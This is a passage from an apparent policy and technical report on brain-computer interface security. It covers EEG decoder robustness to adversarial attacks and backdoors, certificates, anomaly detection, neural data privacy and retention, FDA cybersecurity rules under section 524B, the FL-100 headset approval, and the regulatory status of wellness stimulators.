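Authentication is the best defense against replayed and forged signals because it doesn't depend on recognizing a fake. The codes and serial numbers that protect commands to the example implant could also protect the brain data it sends to the phone. A time stamp covered by the code might help against shifted signals, because the phone could align the data by recording time instead of arrival time.

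The phone should install a new decoder only if it has a valid signature from the maker, and should store it where other apps can't read or replace it. A signature doesn't help if the maker unknowingly trained the decoder on tampered data, so the maker also needs to record where every training example came from and restrict who can add more.

In the system by Mezzina and colleagues, the headset mixes some of its EEG channels in a pattern that keeps changing, and the computer uses a shared secret to check that the mixture is consistent. The system caught 99.996% of simulated attacks, but the simulated attackers didn't know the secret. It detects signals that didn't come through the headset but can't verify that brain activity is genuine, so it would probably miss MIT's attack, in which the false signal enters the headset before the mixing. A maker could get the same protection from standard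 authentication, which cryptographers have examined far more thoroughly.

### Making decoders harder to fool

Adversarial training adds disturbed signals, labeled with the correct answers, to the training data so that the decoder learns to ignore the disturbance. *ORBITAL* (2026), a study of ways to shrink EEG decoders, found that one version of this training raised accuracy under attack by 6.74 percentage points in one setting. A gain of that size wouldn't make an unreliable decoder safe. Zhang and colleagues point out that such defenses aren't guaranteed to work, because they may fail against attacks stronger than those in the training data.

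Another proposal is to use smaller decoders. In *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, Chowdhury and Hossain (2026) tested a lightweight decoder whose accuracy fell from 88% to 73% under attack, while the accuracy of three established decoders fell below 7%. They argue that a smaller model is less likely to learn the fine, noise-like patterns that attackers exploit.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Even without an attack, the established decoders were only 25%, 42% and 48% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing among four choices. The new decoder also combined the outputs of ten trained copies and used images of the signal's frequencies, so its small size may not explain the difference. The results cover only a simple attack that calculates its disturbance in one step.

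Other figures in the same study are harder to explain. At three fixed strengths of disturbance, the new decoder scored between 99.94% and 100%, above its 88% on clean signals. A real attack shouldn't make a decoder more accurate. Chowdhury and Hossain acknowledge that the results look unusually strong and attribute them partly to the combined copies, but the copies don't explain why accuracy rose. A maker should want to see the results repeated before relying on them.

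In a more careful test, Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, found no benefit from making a decoder smaller. They shrank two decoders, either by removing half of the connections or by storing the numbers with less precision, and left everything else in the experiment unchanged. They then attacked each version with a stronger method that adjusts the disturbance over 20 steps.

| Decoder | Accuracy, clean signal | Accuracy under attack |
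|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, full size | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| EEGNet, half the connections | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| EEGNet, lower precision | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| ShallowConvNet, full size | 57.7% | 42.4% |
| ShallowConvNet, half the connections | 57.5% | 42.1% |

The choice of decoder mattered much more than its size. ShallowConvNet kept most of its accuracy under an attack that reduced EEGNet's accuracy to chance. The two were equally accurate on clean signals, so a maker who tested only on those would have no reason to prefer either one.

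The attacks also transferred between versions. A disturbance designed for the full-size EEGNet was 99.4% as effective against the lower-precision version and 96.3% as effective against the version with half the connections. An attacker who obtained the original decoder from a research server could therefore use it to prepare an attack on the smaller copy on a patient's phone.

Makers should be suspicious of very high scores. Chowdhury and Hossain cite a decoder with adversarial training that scored 99.92% under attack on recordings of nine people. Rehman and Shafique tested their decoders on recordings of the same people from a different day than the training data, and they scored below 60% even without an attack. A score near 100% may mean that the test data were too similar to the training data to show how well the decoder would work for a patient, who will use it on days that weren't in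 its training data.

Backdoors need a different remedy. In a 2023 study, Meng and colleagues found that retraining a tampered decoder on a small amount of clean data from the user made the trigger less effective but did not remove the backdoor completely. Retraining also improved accuracy on normal inputs. Many BCIs already need this kind of calibration, so the protection adds little work, but it depends on the attacker being unable to tamper with the calibration data too.

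### What a certificate guarantees

Since any test may miss a stronger attack, some researchers try to prove a limit on how much a disturbance can affect a decoder. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) shows how such a proof, called a certificate, can mislead. In the simplest certificate, if the input changes by at most ε, the decoder's scores change by at most L × ε, where L is calculated from the decoder's weights.

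This statement can be true but useless. Suppose the score for "left hand" is 5, the score for "right hand" is 4, and the certified limit on how far a small disturbance can move the scores is 50. The proof is correct, but a change of just over 1 is enough to turn the wheelchair the wrong way.

In Bindra's experiment, a moderate disturbance reduced EEGNet's average accuracy by 25.7 points, from 59.4% to 33.7%, but the certificate remained valid for all nine people in the dataset. Two older types of decoder, which had no certificates, lost 33 and 24 points.

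Bindra also calculated a stricter certificate, which counts a signal as safe only if the correct answer's lead exceeds roughly √2 × L × ε. It certified none of the signals at any strength of disturbance, so it gave the maker no false reassurance but also no guarantee to rely on. A regulator or hospital shown a "certified robust" decoder should ask whether the proof covers the decoder's final choice, what size of disturbance it holds for, and what share of real signals it applies to.

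Even a strong certificate would cover only small disturbances. A replayed recording can be a normal signal, so no limit on disturbance size would exclude it.

### The false alarm problem

An anomaly detector watches for signals that differ from the user's normal brain activity. Its usefulness depends heavily on how often it is wrong. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal signals and checks once a second would interrupt the user

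0.01 × 3,600 = 36 times an hour.

Over eight hours of use, that makes 288 interruptions. Reducing this to one would require the detector to be wrong in only one of 28,800 checks, or about 0.0035%.

Nearly all the alarms would be false. Suppose somebody attacked the user for ten seconds once a year, and the detector flagged every one of those seconds. If the user ran it eight hours a day, it would give 10 correct alarms and about 105,000 false ones a year, so the user would probably have switched it off long before the attack.

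The detector could wait for three alarms in a row. If false alarms occurred independently, this would reduce them to about one every 278 hours. In practice they come in clusters, because a loose electrode can make every check fail until somebody fixes it. Waiting also gives the attacker three seconds, and Madhavapeddy reports that chains of several attacks often take less than 10 milliseconds.

Ordinary faults are hard to distinguish from attacks. Bindra found that strong sensor noise reduced EEGNet's accuracy by 31 points and heavy channel loss by 29, both more than the moderate attack did. Such faults are also a reason to build the detector, since a user needs to know when the decoder has become unreliable, whatever the cause.

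The response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. If the example device stopped speaking at every alarm, an attacker could silence the woman by setting off the detector. It would be better for the phone to show the sentence and wait for her to approve it with a button, which she could press with her one working arm. The approval shouldn't come through the decoder, because an attacker who controlled the decoder could forge the approval too. An eye tracker might work for someone who can move only their eyes, though it would slow down every sentence that needs approval.

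A wheelchair can handle alarms differently because it can usually stop safely. The maker could let the chair move slowly without confirmation and require a second signal before it speeds up or approaches a curb.

### Controlling where brain data go

Even a decoder that resists every false signal can leak the user's real brain data. *Enhancing the Security & Privacy of Wearable Brain-Computer Interfaces* proposed Argus, a system that uses information-flow control. This method labels sensitive data and checks the label whenever a program tries to pass the data on. For example, a rule might allow raw EEG to reach the decoder but not the internet, even if the app containing the decoder has permission to use the internet for other purposes.

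Ordinary permissions control whether an app may read the data, but usually not what it does with them afterward. Mandal and colleagues exploited this kind of freedom when they used a headset's raw EEG to work out which digits its wearer was speaking or hearing. Information-flow control would still let such an app analyze the signal, but would make it hard for the app to send the results to anyone.

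Argus added less than 15% to memory use and running time, which a phone can handle. But it needs support from the phone's operating system, which a headset maker usually doesn't control. Some information also has to leave the decoder for the device to be useful, and a dishonest app could hide private data in an output the rules allow. Madhavapeddy notes that this approach covers only the systems half of the problem, because it can restrict where a forged brain signal goes but can't detect the forgery.

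### Brain recordings can identify people

A brain recording can identify a person even after their name is removed. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) cites early research showing that differences between people's EEG are stable enough to verify identity. Some developers want to use these differences as a login. Unlike a password, brain activity is hard to replace after someone steals a recording of it.

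Even after software has reduced a brain recording to a few features for another purpose, those features can still identify the person. Bindra trained a model to recognize emotions from the EEG of 15 people, then tested whether the model's internal features also revealed who each person was. The features identified the correct person 48.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% by guessing. The test recordings came from a later session than the training recordings, so the model couldn't succeed just by recognizing one day's conditions. When Bindra shuffled the identities as a check, accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

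Bindra then tried to remove the identifying information. Deleting the 12 directions in the data that best separated the people reduced the first method's accuracy to about 30%, with almost no effect on recognizing emotions. But the accuracy of another identification method fell only from 37% to 34%. A maker who checked only the first method would overestimate the protection, and can't test the methods that an attacker will have in ten years.

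These figures are for choosing among 15 known people, and Mandal and colleagues' 91% is for choosing among 20. Picking one person out of millions would be much harder, but a thief often has a shorter list. A thief who knew that a stolen file came from one clinic's 40 patients, and who had a named recording of one of them from a consumer headset, would face a task similar to these experiments.

Better models can also make old recordings more revealing. Bagley and colleagues' warning about future decoders applies here, and the pace of recent work supports it. Without any outside information about timing, Mandal and colleagues' software could find when someone was speaking or listening, which earlier attacks on EEG couldn't do. Hours of unlabeled recordings that once seemed too tedious to search may therefore be worth stealing.

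Some people who extract more from old recordings will have obtained them legally. In *AI-powered military neurotech*, Sternstein (2026) reports that some scientists worry AI's ability to monitor soldiers' mental states may develop faster than ways to protect the data from misuse. A company that buys a headset maker could also analyze recordings in ways users never expected, unless its contracts or neural privacy laws prevented it.

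### Processing on the device and deleting early

A recording that never leaves the user's device can't leak from a company's server. The example device runs its decoder on the phone, so the woman can speak without sending raw brain signals to the server. The device could send only the finished text, and only when she uses an online service.

*Edge AI Brain–Computer Interfaces System*, a survey of this approach, describes small models and specialized chips that can decode brain signals in real time. The savings vary by decoder. On a small computer made for such tasks, Rehman and Shafique found that lower precision made ShallowConvNet 26% faster and cut its power use by 21%, but EEGNet took twice as long. The maker should also retest the smaller version against attacks, because *ORBITAL* found that shrinking a decoder can change its resistance to them unpredictably.

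When decoding runs locally, someone who takes over the phone or buys the product may be able to copy the decoder and use it to prepare disturbances. Keeping the decoder on a server would make this harder, but would put every patient's recordings in one place. One theft could then expose them all, whereas an attacker who has copied a decoder still needs a way to reach each user's signal. Local processing is therefore the better choice for most products.

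Sending extracted features to the server is a weaker alternative. It reduces the data sent and may hide some details, but Bindra's experiment shows that features can still identify the user, so the maker should protect them as carefully as raw recordings.

The maker does need some recordings on its server, because it retrains the decoder as the woman's brain signals change. The amount at risk depends on how long it keeps them. Suppose the maker stores daily recordings from its 2,000 patients. If it keeps them for five years, a break-in could expose about 3.65 million days of brain activity. If it deletes them after 30 days, the same break-in could expose 60,000 days, about one-sixtieth as much. The smaller figure holds only if the deletion includes backups and copies held by contractors.

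Encryption on the server reduces the risk further, but the maker has to decrypt the recordings to train on them, so an intruder with the right access could read them. Deleting the recordings protects against that intruder and against any later method of analysis. Users can't assume that companies take these precautions. *The CISO's Dilemma*, from ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, cites a review of about 30 consumer neurotechnology companies in which more than 90% offered only vague assurances about protecting brain data.

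Researchers reasonably object to early deletion because long recordings from people with implants are rare, and future patients could benefit from better decoders trained on them. Old recordings might also help an investigator work out whether someone had tampered with a decoder. The maker can meet part of the research need by asking patients for separate permission to keep selected recordings in an archive that isn't connected to the server. For investigations, it can keep records of connections, decoder versions and alarms for longer, since these reveal much less than the recordings about what the patient was thinking or saying.

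## Meeting the security requirements for medical device approval

Before the maker can sell the example device, a regulator (FDA in the United States) has to accept the evidence that the device's safeguards work. FDA's reviewers work mainly from documents, and FDA doesn't require makers to submit source code, so the review depends heavily on the maker's test reports and its own description of the software.

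### Which products the US law covers

In December 2022 Congress made security a legal condition of approval by adding section 524B, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section took effect on March 29, 2023. It applies to any "cyber device", defined as one that contains software the maker installed or authorized, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to attack.

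The phrase "can connect to the internet" is open to interpretation. *It's the Law Now* (Won and Shapiro, 2023) told makers that a device was most likely covered if it used software that connects to the internet. FDA interprets the phrase more broadly and counts any device that could connect by any means, whether or not the maker intended it to. Its examples of qualifying connections include Bluetooth Low Energy, a USB port used only for servicing, and the magnetic coils that some programming devices use to communicate with implants.

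FDA's interpretation appears in a guidance document, which isn't legally binding. A maker could argue that an implant with only a Bluetooth radio can't reach the internet by itself. That argument would be weak for the example implant, which connects to a phone that is online all day, and the maker would have to present it to FDA, which decides on the application.

Section 524B covers the main routes to the US market, including premarket approval (the full review that high-risk devices need) and the shorter 510(k) review for products similar to one already on sale. It doesn't cover permission to run a clinical trial, so Neuralink doesn't have to meet the section's requirements until it applies to sell its implant.

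The law also doesn't apply to devices that FDA approved before it took effect, such as older neurostimulators, unless the maker has to apply for permission to change the product. If the change is unlikely to affect security, such as a new sterilization method, FDA accepts much less evidence. The maker must still supply a plan for handling security flaws and a list of software components, and FDA wants to know whether the device has any critical vulnerabilities.

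### What the maker must supply

The law has three main requirements for a cyber device:

- **A plan for flaws.** The maker must describe how it will find and fix flaws after sale, within a reasonable time, and how it will work with outsiders who report them.
- **Secure development.** The maker must have processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and must provide updates. For the example device, related systems include the update server and the maker's connections to hospital networks.
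- **A software bill of materials.** The maker must list the software components in the product, including commercial and open-source ones.

Breaking the secure development requirement is a prohibited act under the law, so FDA can act against a maker that neglects security after approval.

A software bill of materials lists the software components in a device. If researchers find a flaw in a common networking component, a maker with a complete list can quickly check which of its products contain it. FDA recommends a machine-readable list that covers the maker's own components and any software they depend on. It also wants to know whether each supplier still maintains its component, when support will end, and which known flaws the component has.

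This is part of what the maker of the example device might submit:

| Component | Supplier's support | Known flaws | What the maker should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth software in the implant | Ends in 2031 | None | Arrange a replacement, or obtain the source code |
| Networking library in the tablet | Already ended | One, medium severity | Replace it before applying |
| Encryption library in the implant | Ends in 2035 | None | Reserve memory for a successor |
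| Therapy software in the implant | The maker's own | None found | Test it, since no outside supplier will report flaws |

The support dates matter more for an implant than for most electronics. If a surgeon placed the example implant in 2027 and it lasted 12 years, the patient would still have it in 2039, eight years after support for its Bluetooth software ended. FDA suggests that makers keep a copy of the source code or arrange for a third party to hold one.

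A bill of materials doesn't reveal mistakes in the maker's own code. For example, it would not have listed the shared credential in the FL-100 headset, because a password isn't a software component. The list is also useful only if somebody keeps it up to date and checks it against newly reported flaws.

Some makers worry that publishing the list of software components would help attackers choose a target. FDA lets them share the list only with users, but secrecy offers limited protection because software can already identify many components in a compiled program. FDA recommends that makers use this technique to check their own products.

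### FDA's current guidance

The law leaves the details of the evidence to FDA, which sets them out in guidance. The current version, dated February 3, 2026, replaced one from June 2025. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that it is a Level 2 guidance, FDA's category for minor changes and clarifications.

FDA reissued its cybersecurity guidance the day after a new regulation on how device makers manage quality took effect. The main change was to replace references to the old regulation (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*). NSF's *FDA updates cybersecurity guidance* concludes that the substantive security requirements are unchanged. A maker that prepared its evidence in 2025 will therefore probably need to revise its paperwork more than its device.

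The guidance's "should" statements are recommendations, so makers can choose another approach if it satisfies the law. But makers have good reason to follow the guidance, because FDA can refuse an application with inadequate evidence. Similarity to an older product doesn't guarantee acceptance. FDA gives the example of hospital alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. If the maker couldn't show that the software was safe anyway, FDA would probably reject the comparison with the earlier product.

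### Threat model and architecture views

The application starts with the threat model and an assessment of each risk it identifies. FDA then recommends at least four "architecture views", each a set of diagrams with a written explanation. For the example device, they would answer these questions:

| View | Question for the example device |
|---|---|
| Global system | What connects to the implant, including the patient's phone and home network? |
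| Multi-patient harm | Could one break-in at the server affect all 2,000 patients? |
| Updates and patches | How does new firmware get from the server through the tablet to the implant, and what protects it on the way? |
| Security use cases | What happens when a clinician changes a setting, when the implant restarts, or when it delivers therapy? |

The update view has to include equipment that the maker doesn't control, such as a clinic's network, so describing only a secure server and a secure implant isn't enough.

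Reviewers also look for specific safeguards. The FDA recommends against passwords shared by every unit and master keys stored on a device. It describes authentication as inherently weak if it relies on an unpublished sequence of messages. The radio link that the Leuven team examined relied on this kind of secrecy.

FDA gives less weight to privacy. It generally doesn't consider the loss of confidential health information a direct threat to safety or effectiveness, and it leaves most protection of patient records to other laws. It does expect makers to protect data, such as encryption keys, whose disclosure could lead to patient harm. A maker could therefore have strong evidence that nobody can change a patient's stimulation but much less evidence about who can read years of brain recordings.

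### Testing

Test results are the part of an application that comes closest to showing how the product behaves under attack. FDA recommends several kinds:

- Tests of each safeguard against the threat it is supposed to stop.
- Fuzz testing, in which software sends large numbers of malformed inputs to see whether the device fails.
- Scans for known flaws, and attempts to combine several small flaws into a serious one.
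- Analysis of the code, including a search for hard-coded, default and easily guessed credentials.
- Penetration testing, in which skilled people try to break in.

A penetration test report should state who the testers were, how independent they were of the designers, how long they worked, and what they tried and found. If an outside company did the work, FDA wants the original report, which makes it harder for a maker to leave out an awkward result. The maker should explain any finding it decided not to fix. If it plans to fix one later, it should give a date and estimate how long the update will take to reach devices.

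These details matter because "we carried out a penetration test" could describe two days of work by the designers' colleagues or two months by independent specialists. Even a good report becomes less reassuring as tools improve. At Forescout's ratio of 17 to 1, which is probably too high, an attacker with AI could do in 80 hours what once took 1,360. A two-week manual test would then cover a small part of what such an attacker could try in the same time. Makers can use the same tools, so a reviewer should ask whether the testers used them.

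None of the tests on the FDA's list specifically targets trained decoders. The closest is testing with malformed or unexpected inputs, but a replayed brain signal is well formed and may look normal. A manufacturer could complete every test on the list without learning whether a tiny change to the brain signal makes its decoder choose the wrong word.

FDA's 2021 guidance on implanted BCIs does little to fill this gap. It covers implants for people with paralysis or amputation and deals mainly with laboratory testing and trial design, so makers have to rely on the general guidance for security. More specific advice on trained models may follow. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October include finalizing its guidance on AI-enabled devices, which has been a draft since January 2025.

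### Labeling

FDA counts the user manual and other instructions as labeling. It suggests that labeling list every connection that sends or receives data, explain how to install updates, and state when the maker will stop providing them. It also suggests that labeling explain how to erase private data before disposal and give users access to the software bill of materials.

Labeling can also shift security work to people who can't do it. The woman with the example device, unlike a hospital's security team, probably can't use a list of network connections. FDA therefore recommends that makers' usability tests cover any security task they give to users. If the woman needs help to install an update on her phone, the maker shouldn't rely only on a paragraph in the manual.

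### The main standards

Device makers in many countries use the same international standards to organize this evidence. FDA has incorporated one of them, ISO 13485, into its new quality regulation.

| Standard | What it adds | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | A method for identifying hazards, judging how likely and serious the harm is, and reducing the risk | How likely a deliberate attack is |
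| IEC 81001-5-1 | Security tasks for each stage of developing and maintaining health software | That the finished software has no serious flaws |
| ANSI/AAMI SW96 | A way to connect security risks with the safety assessment under ISO 14971 | That the maker judged each risk correctly |
| ISO 13485 | Company-wide procedures for design, suppliers, records and corrections | That a particular product is secure |

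ISO 14971 and IEC 81001-5-1 complement each other because attackers can turn a rare fault into a frequent one. Suppose one in 100,000 messages makes the example implant restart. At 100 messages a day, it would restart about once every 1,000 days, which a safety team might reasonably accept. An attacker who learned which message causes the restart could send it every minute. FDA therefore recommends that makers reassess known software faults for their effect on security.

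A certificate for any of these standards is mainly evidence about a company's process. It makes careless mistakes less likely, but two companies can follow the same process and build devices of very different quality. A hospital comparing devices would learn more from the test reports.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has no single counterpart to section 524B. Its Medical Device Regulation requires makers to follow the state of the art in software development, including information security, and to protect devices as far as possible against unauthorized access that could stop them from working as intended. Makers must also state what hardware, networks and security measures the device needs. The regulation doesn't explicitly require a software bill of materials.

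MDCG 2019-16, guidance endorsed by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, explains how to meet these requirements. It covers secure design, risk management, testing, instructions for users and monitoring after sale. Like FDA's guidance, it isn't legally binding. It was published in December 2019 and had a minor revision in 2020, before today's AI tools existed.

European governments usually leave device reviews to independent organizations called notified bodies, which they authorize to audit makers and examine the technical documents for higher-risk products. An implanted stimulator is in the highest risk class, so a notified body has to assess its design before the maker can apply the CE mark and sell it. The maker chooses the notified body and pays its fees. National authorities supervise the notified bodies, but the quality of a security review still depends on the chosen body's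 expertise.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the regulation to make cybersecurity an explicit requirement and to oblige makers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the proposal before it can become law.

For a company that sells in both the United States and Europe, much of the work overlaps. NSF notes that the FDA's adoption of ISO 13485 brings its expectations closer to Europe's. Britain accepts many devices with a CE mark, so European decisions affect British patients too. China, where the NEO implant is on sale, has its own cybersecurity guideline for device registration, revised in 2022. Makers there have to submit security documents with their applications.

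### What the FL-100's approval shows

The FL-100 is a useful test of the US system because FDA reviewed it after section 524B took effect, and CISA disclosed a serious flaw in it eight months after approval. Some of the obvious questions about the case can be answered from FDA's records, but the most important one cannot.

FDA approved the headset on December 8, 2025, according to its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025). FDA's approval database shows the application arrived on August 7, 2023. The approval order lists seven amendments, the last from October 2025.

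| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 29, 2023 | Section 524B takes effect |
| August 7, 2023 | FDA receives the application |
| September 28, 2023 | Official filing date of the application |
| October 1, 2023 | Cybersecurity joins FDA's checklist for refusing incomplete applications |
| December 8, 2025 | FDA approves the headset |
| July 2026 | Flow releases the fix |
| August 13, 2026 | CISA publishes its advisory |

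Section 524B almost certainly applied. The application came more than four months after the law took effect, it used a route the law covers, and the headset contains software and a Bluetooth link. This is an inference, because neither the approval order nor the cybersecurity paragraph in FDA's summary mentions the section. According to Won and Shapiro, security became part of the "refuse to accept" checklist on October 1, 2023, so the application passed its first check just before FDA began rejecting applications for missing security documents, though the legal requirement already existed.

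The public record does not show whether the version FDA reviewed contained the shared credential. FDA's summary and approval order give no firmware version, and NVD's entry for the flaw lists no affected versions. The reviewed version probably did contain it, because CISA describes the credential as shared by all units, the headset has been on sale in Europe since 2019, and OffSeq dates the fix to seven months after approval. But Flow could have introduced the credential in a later update.

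FDA's published account of its security review is two sentences long. In it, FDA states that the software consisted of the app, a web portal for clinicians and the server, and that it reviewed the software and cybersecurity "when the PMA was submitted" and found the documentation adequate. The account doesn't mention the headset's firmware, which Flow later had to update, but the reviewers may have examined the firmware and left it out of such a short summary.

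The summary also describes the documentation as consistent with a "major" level of concern, a term from an older FDA scale for how badly a software failure could hurt a patient. In its current guidance, FDA warns against using a general software rating to decide how much security evidence a product needs, because a product with a small software risk can have a large security risk.

The draft manual that FDA posted with the approval contains a clearer warning sign. Flow Neuroscience's *User Manual* (2025) states that the Bluetooth connection uses a "non-secure mode" in which "authentication and encryption are bypassed." The headset must still have had some login of its own, since the shared credential bypassed one. FDA lets makers use their own protection instead of Bluetooth's built-in security, but the manual's statement should have led a reviewer to ask what protection this headset used.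 The published documents don't show whether any reviewer asked this.

The manual has no instructions for installing updates, no date when security support will end and no list of software components, all of which FDA suggests giving users. It gives a maximum current of 2 milliamps but doesn't explain whether the circuit or the software enforces this limit. FDA's database lists a second labeling document, which might contain some of this information.

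If the reviewed version contained the credential, Flow may not have searched the firmware for hard-coded credentials, the search may have missed this one, or FDA may have accepted evidence that didn't cover the firmware. These explanations would call for different remedies, so the case doesn't show whether the law, the guidance or the review needs to change. FDA could settle the question by publishing which firmware version it reviewed and what the security tests covered.

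The flaw probably exposed more people outside the United States than inside it. *Flow Neuroscience Launches FDA-Approved At-Home tDCS Treatment for Major Depressive Disorder* (Pennic, 2026) reported the US launch on September 8, 2026, after the fix was available. By then the headset had been on sale in the European Union and Britain for about seven years. The European system also allowed a product with this credential to reach patients, though here too an update may have introduced the credential.

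### Which requirements still work against better attackers

An approval requirement still protects a device against capable automated attackers if meeting it changes the device in a way that they can't undo with more effort. Other requirements are useful mainly as records of how carefully the maker worked.

| Requirement | Effect of better attackers |
|---|---|
| Separate keys for each unit, signed updates | Little, if the maker implements them correctly |
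| No hard-coded credentials | Little, once the maker has removed them from all the software |
| Analysis of multi-patient harm | Little, if it leads to a safer design; otherwise it is only a description |
| Penetration and fuzz testing | Weakens the result over time, unless testers use equally good tools and repeat the work |
| Software bill of materials | Makes it more valuable, but only if the maker acts on new flaws quickly |
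| Risk scores and management reports | Makes old ones misleading, especially if they assume an unskilled attacker |
| Instructions and warnings to users | Weakens them, since users have less time to act |

The documents are useful. A new engineer fixing an implant ten years after its design will need the diagrams, and a threat model can reveal a dangerous connection before anyone builds it. But a reviewer who finds every document present and well written still doesn't know whether the firmware contains a shared password.

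Approval also takes long enough for security evidence to become outdated. The FL-100's application was with FDA for 28 months. If FDA reviewed its security only at the start, as the summary's wording suggests, the evidence was more than two years old when FDA approved the headset. The NCSC's warning about outdated risk analyses would apply to evidence that old. It would be sensible to repeat the automated tests on the final firmware shortly before approval and record exactly which version passed. This would take only days and would avoid the kind of uncertainty there is over the FL-100.

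### Staff, cost and delay

Better evidence helps only if FDA has staff who can question it. In 2025 the agency cut its workforce, including in its device center. The center is on a hiring spree after significant staff losses, according to a MedTech Dive report linked in Reuter (2026), *Medtech leaders discuss AI, cybersecurity and M&A at AdvaMed's The MedTech Conference*. Officials said at the same conference in October that they were focused on restaffing, according to RAPS's *Tarver*.

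*The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in November that the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies. That figure covers the whole agency and comes from an article about drug companies, so it doesn't show how many security reviewers the device center lacks. Even a handful of missing reviewers could matter, because few people understand both medical devices and computer security, and they can earn more in industry. New staff also need time to learn which of a manufacturer's answers to question further.

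FDA approved the FL-100 in the same year as the cuts, but its records show no link between the two. The long review also isn't evidence that security requirements delay approval. FDA's summary describes moderate uncertainty about the treatment's benefit, partly because patients may have guessed whether they were getting real stimulation, and this uncertainty could account for much of the review time.

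Makers have a reasonable complaint about cost, particularly those with few patients. If the security evidence for an implant costs $500,000, that is $250 per patient for a product with 2,000 patients, but $10,000 per patient for one with 50. Many BCIs have closer to 50 patients, and a small company might abandon a useful device because of the expense.

Delay also harms patients. If 2,000 people were waiting for the example device, a three-month delay would deprive them of 500 patient-years of use in total. But some security problems are far easier to correct before approval. During design, a maker can replace a chip that can't check signatures, whereas once the device is implanted, replacing the chip would require surgery on every patient. It makes sense to accept delay for problems like this and to be more flexible about paperwork or flaws that a routine update can fix.

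FDA already allows some of this flexibility. It expects less evidence for products with lower security risk, accepts existing documents instead of requiring new ones in its own format, and encourages makers to discuss their security design early in development. Early discussion is especially valuable for an implant, because the maker can still change the hardware. These discussions take reviewers' time, so staff shortages could limit the help that would save makers the most money.

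## Consumer headsets and research implants outside device approval

Many neural devices reach people without a review like the FL-100's. Companies sell headsets and stimulators for sleep, focus or stress as wellness products, and researchers test implants, including most BCIs that record brain activity, in clinical trials. Section 524B applies only when a maker asks FDA for permission to sell a medical device, so it covers neither group.

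### FDA's test for wellness products

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on January 6, covers products that their makers intend only for general wellness and that present a low risk to users and other people. FDA doesn't intend to examine whether these products are medical devices or whether they follow the rules for medical devices.

Whether a headset meets the condition on use depends on what its maker claims. FDA accepts claims about relaxation, stress, sleep, concentration and learning, but not claims to treat an anxiety disorder or restore a function lost to disease. The same EEG headset could therefore meet the condition if marketed as a concentration aid but not if marketed as a treatment for ADHD.

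A product isn't low risk if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body, or uses a technology that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls. FDA also recommends asking whether it already regulates products of the same type. It gives a neurostimulator marketed as improving memory as one example of a product that is not low risk, because electrical stimulation carries risks.

The FDA's 2026 general wellness guidance replaced the 2019 version and is more permissive toward wearables that measure the body. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) argues that the agency has shifted what it considers low risk, while Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* argues that the changes are not a wholesale revision. Non-invasive sensors may now estimate values such as blood pressure for wellness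 purposes, as long as the product doesn't diagnose disease, guide treatment or claim medical accuracy. Most recording headsets probably qualify as general wellness products if their makers stay within those limits, but most stimulating headsets probably don't.

The guidance doesn't mention cybersecurity. The maker applies the test itself and will normally assume the product works as designed. A headset that broadcasts brain signals without encryption can pass, because intercepted data don't physically injure anyone. A stimulator should fail if an attacker could switch off its safety limits, but the maker may not know about the flaw when it applies the test.

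### Pulsetto's legal status

Pulsetto's neck-worn stimulator is on sale in the United States as a wellness product, and it has hidden commands that can disable its safety mechanisms. According to promotional text on Newswire, the stimulator is not a medical device, and the FDA has neither cleared nor approved it. Wright (2025) writes in National Geographic that consumer vagus nerve stimulators in general are available without FDA oversight.

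The product probably does not meet FDA's test. Pulsetto's manual lists the product's uses as reducing stress, coping with anxiety and improving sleep, which are mostly acceptable wellness claims. But the manual also describes a technology that lets customers "treat conditions such as stress, poor sleep, and anxiety", and treating a condition is a medical purpose.

The risk condition is harder to meet. FDA objected to the memory stimulator because it delivers electrical stimulation, and sleep and stress stimulators do too. FDA also regulates similar products. It puts head-worn stimulators for insomnia and stress in class II, the middle risk class, according to Neurotech Reports' *Transcutaneous Devices Face Array of Classification Codes*. GammaCore, a handheld vagus nerve stimulator that patients press against the neck to treat headaches, is in the same class.

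Pulsetto's own warnings also suggest that the product carries more than a low risk. In its manual, the company tells people with pacemakers not to use the product and lists irregular heartbeat among the complications of other vagus nerve stimulators. In the version it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), Pulsetto adds that these complications could occur with its own product.

The stimulator therefore probably falls outside the wellness policy, though FDA doesn't appear to have ruled on it publicly. If FDA agreed, it could treat the stimulator as an unapproved medical device and demand that Pulsetto stop selling it. To return to the market, the company would probably have to submit an application, which would trigger section 524B and its duty to fix security flaws.

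Customers could easily believe that a regulator has checked the product. Pulsetto's support page presents FCC certification as proof that the device is "approved for well-being use", safe and based on scientific evidence. The FCC regulates communications, and the FCC notice in the manual is about radio interference.

European law regulates non-medical brain stimulators partly according to where the current goes. In a December 2022 regulation, the European Commission (2022) assigned class III, the highest risk class, to non-medical equipment that sends currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on qualification and classification of Annex XVI products* (2023) gives stimulators that enhance cognitive performance as an example and doesn't mention devices worn on the neck.

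Pulsetto's product is probably outside that rule, because its current enters through the neck. It could still be an ordinary medical device if European authorities decided that its claim to treat anxiety gave it a medical purpose. Pulsetto advertises the stimulator as "CE Certified" on its sales page, but a CE mark can also show compliance with radio or electrical safety rules instead of medical device rules. Neither version of the manual gives a European or American device class.

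### US consumer protection law

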